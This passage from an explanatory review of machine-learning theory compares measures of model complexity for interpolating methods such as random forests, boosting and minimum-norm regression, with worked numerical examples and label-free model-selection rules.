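Most of *Why do Random Forests Work?* applies the measure to the narrower question of why a forest predicts better than one of its trees. It uses the same 500 simulated examples. Without the bootstrap, every forest of fully grown trees used 500 effective parameters at the training inputs. At new inputs, the number fell as the forest gained trees, and fell further when each split could choose from fewer features. The formula with P predicts this pattern.

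Lower complexity at new inputs does not always reduce test error, however. In forests of 50 trees, test error was U-shaped in the share of features available at each split. Some randomness in the splits reduced error, but too much increased it because the trees averaged over neighbours that had little to do with the new input. On two real datasets, Miami house prices and the critical temperatures of superconductors, even very random splits did not increase test error.

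Forests of smaller trees, which could not fit every label, also used fewer effective parameters at new inputs than at training inputs. The difference shrank quickly as the trees got smaller. Forests with at most 100, 200 or 500 leaves per tree had almost the same test error, although their training errors differed widely. In boosting with a learning rate of 0.05, by contrast, effective parameters rose with every round at both kinds of input, but more slowly at new inputs. This fits the earlier view that a boosting round is more like adding a leaf to a tree than adding a tree to a forest.

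The researchers also created test inputs by shifting each training input by a random amount. The further the test inputs were from the training inputs, the fewer effective parameters the same forest used. A distant input shares a leaf with different training inputs in different trees, so the forest averages over more labels. A single fully grown tree used 500 effective parameters at every distance.

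Forests beat single trees at new inputs even when the labels had no noise. Textbooks attribute a forest's advantage entirely to lower variance, which is correct under the usual definition because a forest has the same average prediction as one of its trees. But that definition counts the randomness in building the trees as variance, and the 2024 paper argues that this hides another advantage. Unlike a single full-size tree, a forest of full-size trees can predict a mixture of several labels. If the truth at a new input lies between the labels around it, the best possible forest is closer to the truth than the best possible tree.

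To test this, the researchers trained 50 versions of each model on the same noiseless data, changing only the random choices, and picked the version with the lowest test error. With random feature selection, the best forest was much better than the best single tree, and the forests were closer to their best version than the trees were to theirs. The pattern was the same on the two regression datasets and on two classification datasets. The test is approximate because the researchers chose one best model for the whole test set, while their definition allows a different best model at each input.

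This brings the critics of the forest curve closer to Belkin and colleagues, because the 2024 paper accepts that averaging enlarges the set of available functions. Unlike the 2019 account, it measures complexity by the number of effective parameters at new inputs, which falls while the set of functions grows. This number describes only the fitted forest, whereas the set contains everything a forest could predict.

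## Can one measure of complexity compare models that fit the training data perfectly?

The count of effective parameters at new inputs can distinguish two interpolating models, but it is awkward to use as a general measure. It requires the weight that a model puts on each training label, which a neural network, for example, does not provide. Its scale is also hard to interpret as a number of parameters. Patil and colleagues proposed a measure that applies to any prediction method and never exceeds n − 1.

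### Counts that stop at n

At the training inputs, every interpolating linear smoother has n degrees of freedom and n effective parameters. A third count for these inputs, derived from the expected training error, equals twice the degrees of freedom minus the effective parameters. For least squares with p < n features, all three counts equal p. For an interpolating linear smoother, the third count is 2n − n = n, so none of the three can distinguish between two such models.

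Researchers who study neural networks have borrowed a fourth count from Bayesian statistics. It uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves as the coefficients move away from their fitted values. If the Hessian has eigenvalues θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and the fit has a penalty α on the squared coefficients, the count is

Σⱼ θⱼ/(θⱼ + α)

A direction in parameter space counts as almost one parameter if the loss is sharply curved along it and almost none if the loss is flat. Sharp curvature means that the data closely determine the model's position in that direction. David MacKay proposed this way of counting parameters in 1991, and Wesley Maddox, Gregory Benton and Andrew Gordon Wilson applied it to large networks in 2020.

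In linear regression, the eigenvalues of the Hessian are the squared singular values of the training inputs, so the formula is the same as the one for the degrees of freedom of ridge regression, with α in place of λ. In the limit as α shrinks to zero, which is unpenalised regression, every nonzero eigenvalue counts as one and the total is the smaller of n and p. Curth and colleagues therefore argue that this count cannot explain the second descent.

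A small penalty does not help. With 100 observations, independent features of variance 1 and α = 1, the large-sample formula gives a count of about 90 at 100 features, 99 at 200 and 99.9 at 1,000. Extra features enlarge the singular values, so the count rises towards n while the test error falls from its peak.

### Matching a model to a least-squares fit

Patil and colleagues start from the fact that least squares on d features has an optimism of 2σ²d/n at the training inputs. The classical degrees of freedom of any other model therefore equal the number of features at which least squares has the same optimism. For a model with 12 degrees of freedom, training error understates prediction error at those inputs by as much as it does for a regression with 12 coefficients.

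Put this way, the definition requires a quantity to match and a family of reference models. Patil and colleagues kept least squares as the reference but replaced the optimism at the training inputs with the optimism at new inputs, which is the test error at new inputs minus the training error.

The reference now needs a more careful description, because the error of least squares at new inputs depends on where the inputs come from. The definition assumes normally distributed inputs and labels that are a weighted sum of the d features plus noise of variance σ². Least squares then has an expected training error of σ²(1 − d/n) and an expected test error of σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1)). Subtracting gives

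optimism of the reference = σ² × [d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

The formula does not depend on the true coefficients or the correlations between features. In large samples, it also holds for many features that are not normally distributed.

With n = 100, the expression in brackets is 1.52 at d = 50, 10.9 at d = 90 and 98.98 at d = 98, and it becomes infinite at d = 99. Somewhere between 0 and n − 1 it takes every positive value exactly once, so any model's optimism matches one value of d. That value, which need not be a whole number, is the model's degrees of freedom at new inputs. If x is the model's optimism divided by σ², then

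d = ½ × [2n − 1 + nx − √((2n − 1 + nx)² − 4(n − 1)nx)]

The measure has two versions, which differ in the labels used. The "intrinsic" version uses pure noise with variance σ² as the labels for both training and testing, which shows how strongly the method overfits when there is nothing to learn. The "emergent" version uses the real labels, so anything the model fails to learn about the signal also adds to its optimism.

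### Minimum-norm regression on pure noise

The pure-noise version is easy to work out for minimum-norm regression with independent, normally distributed features. Past the threshold the training error is zero. The test error is σ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)), and so is the optimism. The degrees of freedom are the d that solves

d/n + d/(n − d − 1) = 1 + n/(p − n − 1)

With 100 observations and 102 features, the right side of the equation is 101 and d is 98.0. Increasing the number of features to 200 reduces the right side to 2.01 and d to 58.2. When there are fewer features than observations, the model is itself a reference model, so d equals the number of features, p.

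| Features | Effective parameters at new inputs | Degrees of freedom at new inputs, pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 43.5 | 30 |
| 50 | 102 | 50 |
| 98 | 9,800 | 98 |
| 102 | 10,000 | 98.0 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 90.9 |
| 200 | 101 | 58.2 |
| 500 | 25.1 | 44.2 |
| 1,000 | 11.1 | 40.9 |

On this scale, a fit with 1,000 coefficients overfits noise about as much as least squares on 41 features. It has ten times as many parameters as the model at the peak but the same classical degrees of freedom.

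The two measures in the table always rank interpolating linear smoothers in the same order. The optimism on pure noise, divided by σ², is 1 plus the number of effective parameters divided by n, so the two measures rise together. This holds across methods. For example, one-nearest-neighbour regression on 100 examples uses 100 effective parameters and has 58.1 degrees of freedom at new inputs, almost the same as a minimum-norm fit on 200 features.

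Degrees of freedom and effective parameters can disagree about which of two models is more complex when only one of them interpolates. Least squares on 30 features has 30 degrees of freedom, fewer than the 40.9 of the minimum-norm fit on 1,000 features. But label noise changes its predictions at new inputs much more, and it uses 43.5 effective parameters against 11.1. The measures disagree because degrees of freedom are based on optimism, which includes the training error. Any model that fits pure noise exactly has a training error of zero and a test error of at least σ², so its degrees of freedom cannot fall below 37.9 when n = 100. A model that memorised the training labels and predicted zero everywhere else would have 37.9 degrees of freedom, while one that always predicted zero would have 0, although the two make identical predictions at every new input.

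Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measure is used for. A measure of how far to distrust the training error should count the memorised labels, because they make that error misleading, but a measure of how noisy the predictions are should not. The floor doesn't affect comparisons between interpolating models, because it is the same for all of them.

### The version that includes the signal

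With real labels, the measure is circular for interpolating models. An interpolating model has no training error, so its optimism, the gap between test and training error, equals its test error. Its emergent degrees of freedom are therefore the test error on a different scale, and plotting one against the other must give a single rising curve. The plot cannot show why one interpolating model predicts better than another.

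The result also depends heavily on σ². In the earlier example with 100 observations, 1,000 equally relevant features and a noise variance of 1, least squares on ten of the features has an optimism of 5.47, which corresponds to 81.5 degrees of freedom. The measure counts the noise from the 990 omitted features as complexity. Minimum-norm regression on all 1,000 features has 94.8 degrees of freedom.

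In practice the analyst does not know σ². Patil and colleagues suggest estimating the optimism by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, and substituting the test error of the best available model for σ². In the worked example, the best model has a test error of 23.6. Using that value instead of σ² = 1 reduces the degrees of freedom from 81.5 to about 11 for the model with ten features, and from 94.8 to 37.9 for the one with 1,000 features. Because the results depend so heavily on an uncertain estimate of σ², they are hard to compare between studies.

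The emergent version includes the signal, while the intrinsic version uses pure noise. Patil and colleagues proved that the emergent version is never lower than the intrinsic one for least squares, minimum-norm regression, ridge regression and other smoothers that minimise a penalised sum of squares. The difference, which they call the degrees of freedom due to bias, shows what the intrinsic version leaves out.

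### Lasso, forests and nearest neighbours

For ridge regression, the intrinsic version of the complexity measure falls steadily to zero as the penalty grows. For minimum-norm regression in large samples, it rises until there are as many features as observations, then falls as more features are added, even when the features are correlated.

The same is true of the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, the kind of solution that boosting in small steps approaches, but its degrees of freedom fall more slowly. With ten independent features per observation, the large-sample formulas give 49 degrees of freedom per 100 observations, compared with 41 for the minimum-norm fit. This matches the finding that boosting spreads noise over fewer building blocks and has higher test error as a result.

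In a lasso simulation with 200 observations and 30 features, the intrinsic version matched the classical count, which is the average number of nonzero coefficients. With 300 features, the intrinsic version was lower, and the gap widened as the lasso kept more coefficients. A lasso fit with many nonzero coefficients thus overfits less, when judged on new inputs, than a model with the same number of freely fitted coefficients.

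Patil and colleagues also repeated the 2019 forest design on simulated data, with 2,000 training examples, 50 features and a linear signal four times as strong as the noise. Test error again showed double descent. The classical degrees of freedom rose until the threshold and then stayed constant, but both new versions fell as trees were added. This supports Curth and colleagues' account of forests without relying on the squared weights, which leave out the search for splits. The pure-noise version includes the overfitting that comes from this search, because it grows the trees afresh on noise labels.

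Comparisons between methods gave less consistent results. On data from a linear model, a well-tuned ridge regression predicted best but had many more emergent degrees of freedom than well-tuned nearest neighbours. On data designed to suit forests, the forest predicted best and had more emergent degrees of freedom than either of the other two. A low count therefore doesn't show that a method suits the problem. Nearest neighbours can have a low count because it averages over so many examples that it misses most of the pattern.

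*Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (Luo and Zhu, 2025) also measures complexity by optimism at new inputs. Like Luan and colleagues, Luo and Zhu multiply the optimism by a constant instead of looking up the matching regression. On pure noise, the multiplier n/(2σ²) gives 5,050 for the minimum-norm fit with 102 features and 56 for the one with 1,000, so the two fits rank in the same order as before, but the measure is no longer capped at n − 1. Luo and Zhu derived large-sample formulas for linear and kernel regression. For other methods, the optimism can be estimated by simulation or resampling. They also found that neural networks with a common type of unit behave differently from kernel models under this measure.

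### Two measures for regression alone

Raaz Dwivedi and colleagues (2020) based their measure on minimum description length, a principle that treats learning as compression. The best model allows the shortest message from which a recipient could reconstruct the labels, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. Fitting noise shortens the second part of the message but lengthens the first. For linear models, they define complexity using the shortest such message that a good family of ridge regressions can supply. The measure therefore describes well-penalised fits, and is less informative about the unpenalised fit that produces the peak.

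Michał Dereziński, Feynman Liang and Michael Mahoney (2020) asked which ridge penalty a minimum-norm fit imitates. Suppose that the features vary independently, with variances s₁, s₂ and so on. The implied penalty is the λ that solves

n = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + λ)

The sum is the formula for the degrees of freedom of ridge regression, with the true variances in place of the squared singular values. λ is the value that makes the sum equal n. If all p features have variance 1, then λ = p/n − 1. With 100 observations, λ is 0.02 at 102 features, 1 at 200 and 9 at 1,000. A penalty of 9 shrinks each coefficient to 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, of its size. The minimum-norm fit in the worked example recovers the same share of the signal on average.

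This equation describes the second descent without counting parameters. Each feature added beyond n strengthens an implicit penalty, which reduces variance but also loses some signal. The same equation appears in the formulas that Patil and colleagues derived for minimum-norm regression. It has no obvious counterpart for trees, which have no list of feature variances to put into it.

### Choosing a model without test labels

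The usual way to choose between models is validation, which compares their errors on labelled data set aside for the purpose. Effective parameters at new inputs can be computed without labels, which are often harder to get than the inputs. Curth and colleagues tried using effective parameters to choose between boosted models that fit the training data almost exactly.

One boosting experiment tested 42 settings, combining six limits on the number of leaves per tree (10, 50, 100, 200, 500 and no limit) with seven learning rates from 0.02 to 0.85. Each model trained until its squared training error fell below 0.0001, and models that had not reached this after 500 rounds were excluded. Among the rest, models with fewer effective parameters at the test inputs tended to have lower test error, and the one with the fewest had the lowest. An oracle that could see the test labels also picked the best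 model among those that stopped short of interpolation, and its choice performed about as well as the interpolating model with the fewest effective parameters.

Curth and colleagues call this "anecdotal evidence", which is fair because it comes from one experiment with one method, and the 42 settings are variations on the same setup, not 42 independent tests. The experiment also included no comparison with ordinary validation. The oracle's result means that choosing only among interpolating models did not improve accuracy over stopping earlier.

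A more basic problem is that the count measures how much a model averages the training labels, not whether it averages the right ones. A model that returned the stored label at each training input and the overall mean everywhere else would interpolate, and would use just one effective parameter at new inputs. Choosing the interpolating model with the lowest count would almost always select this one, even though its predictions would be useless. The rule can also mislead when all the candidates are sensible. In the misspecified regression problem that Hastie and colleagues analysed, test error reached a low point past the interpolation threshold, then slowly rose again as features were added. The count keeps falling as features are added, so the rule would select the largest model, which may predict little better than always guessing zero.

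*What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, a much larger test published in November 2026, uses a related quantity for classifiers. It is the entropy, or unpredictability, of a method's predictions at one new input when the method is retrained on many fresh samples. The entropy is zero if every sample leads to the same class. For minimum-norm regression, a version for numerical predictions increases with the sum of squared weights, so at any one input it ranks models exactly as effective parameters do. For trees, it measures more than effective parameters do, because retraining also changes the splits.

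An artificial task with 4,096 training examples shows how the quantity behaves. Only one of the 17 features matters, and noise flips 15% of the labels on average. Five methods fit these noisy labels almost perfectly. The last column gives each method's error rate on new data minus the lowest achievable rate.

| Method | Entropy of predictions (bits) | Excess error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels plus a majority vote elsewhere | 0.007 | 0.001 |
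| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| One nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Single full-depth tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The first method is only an illustration. It returns the stored label for any input in the training data, and otherwise takes a vote among the training examples with the same value of the one relevant feature. It memorises as much noise as the single tree, but almost none of that noise affects its predictions on new inputs.

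To use the idea on a single dataset, one trains each candidate separately on two halves of the data, compares the two sets of predictions on unlabelled inputs, and picks the candidate whose predictions agree most. On 15 real datasets with label noise, this rule had 60% less regret (the extra error from not choosing the best candidate) than validation on a held-out set and 44% less than two-fold cross-validation. It matched five-fold cross-validation with a quarter of the computation. Noisy labels make validation less reliable, so these datasets favoured a rule that compares candidates without labels, though real labels are often noisy too.

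The theory behind the rule requires that each candidate's most frequent prediction is correct at almost every input. Flexible interpolating classifiers come close to meeting this condition. In the paper's simulations with label noise, wrong majority predictions accounted for only about 4% of the excess error. The rule fails for candidates that underfit, since a classifier that always predicts the same class gives identical predictions whatever sample it is trained on. It also fails when noise corrupts some classes much more than others, because classifiers trained on different samples then tend to make the same mistake.

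The rule is less dependable in regression. Choosing the model whose fits to two halves of the data vary least works well if the candidates have similar bias, but a model can fit numerical labels exactly and still have large bias. In the worked example, nearly all of the best model's error comes from signal it fails to capture. Two fits on different halves would share that error, so comparing them would not reveal it.
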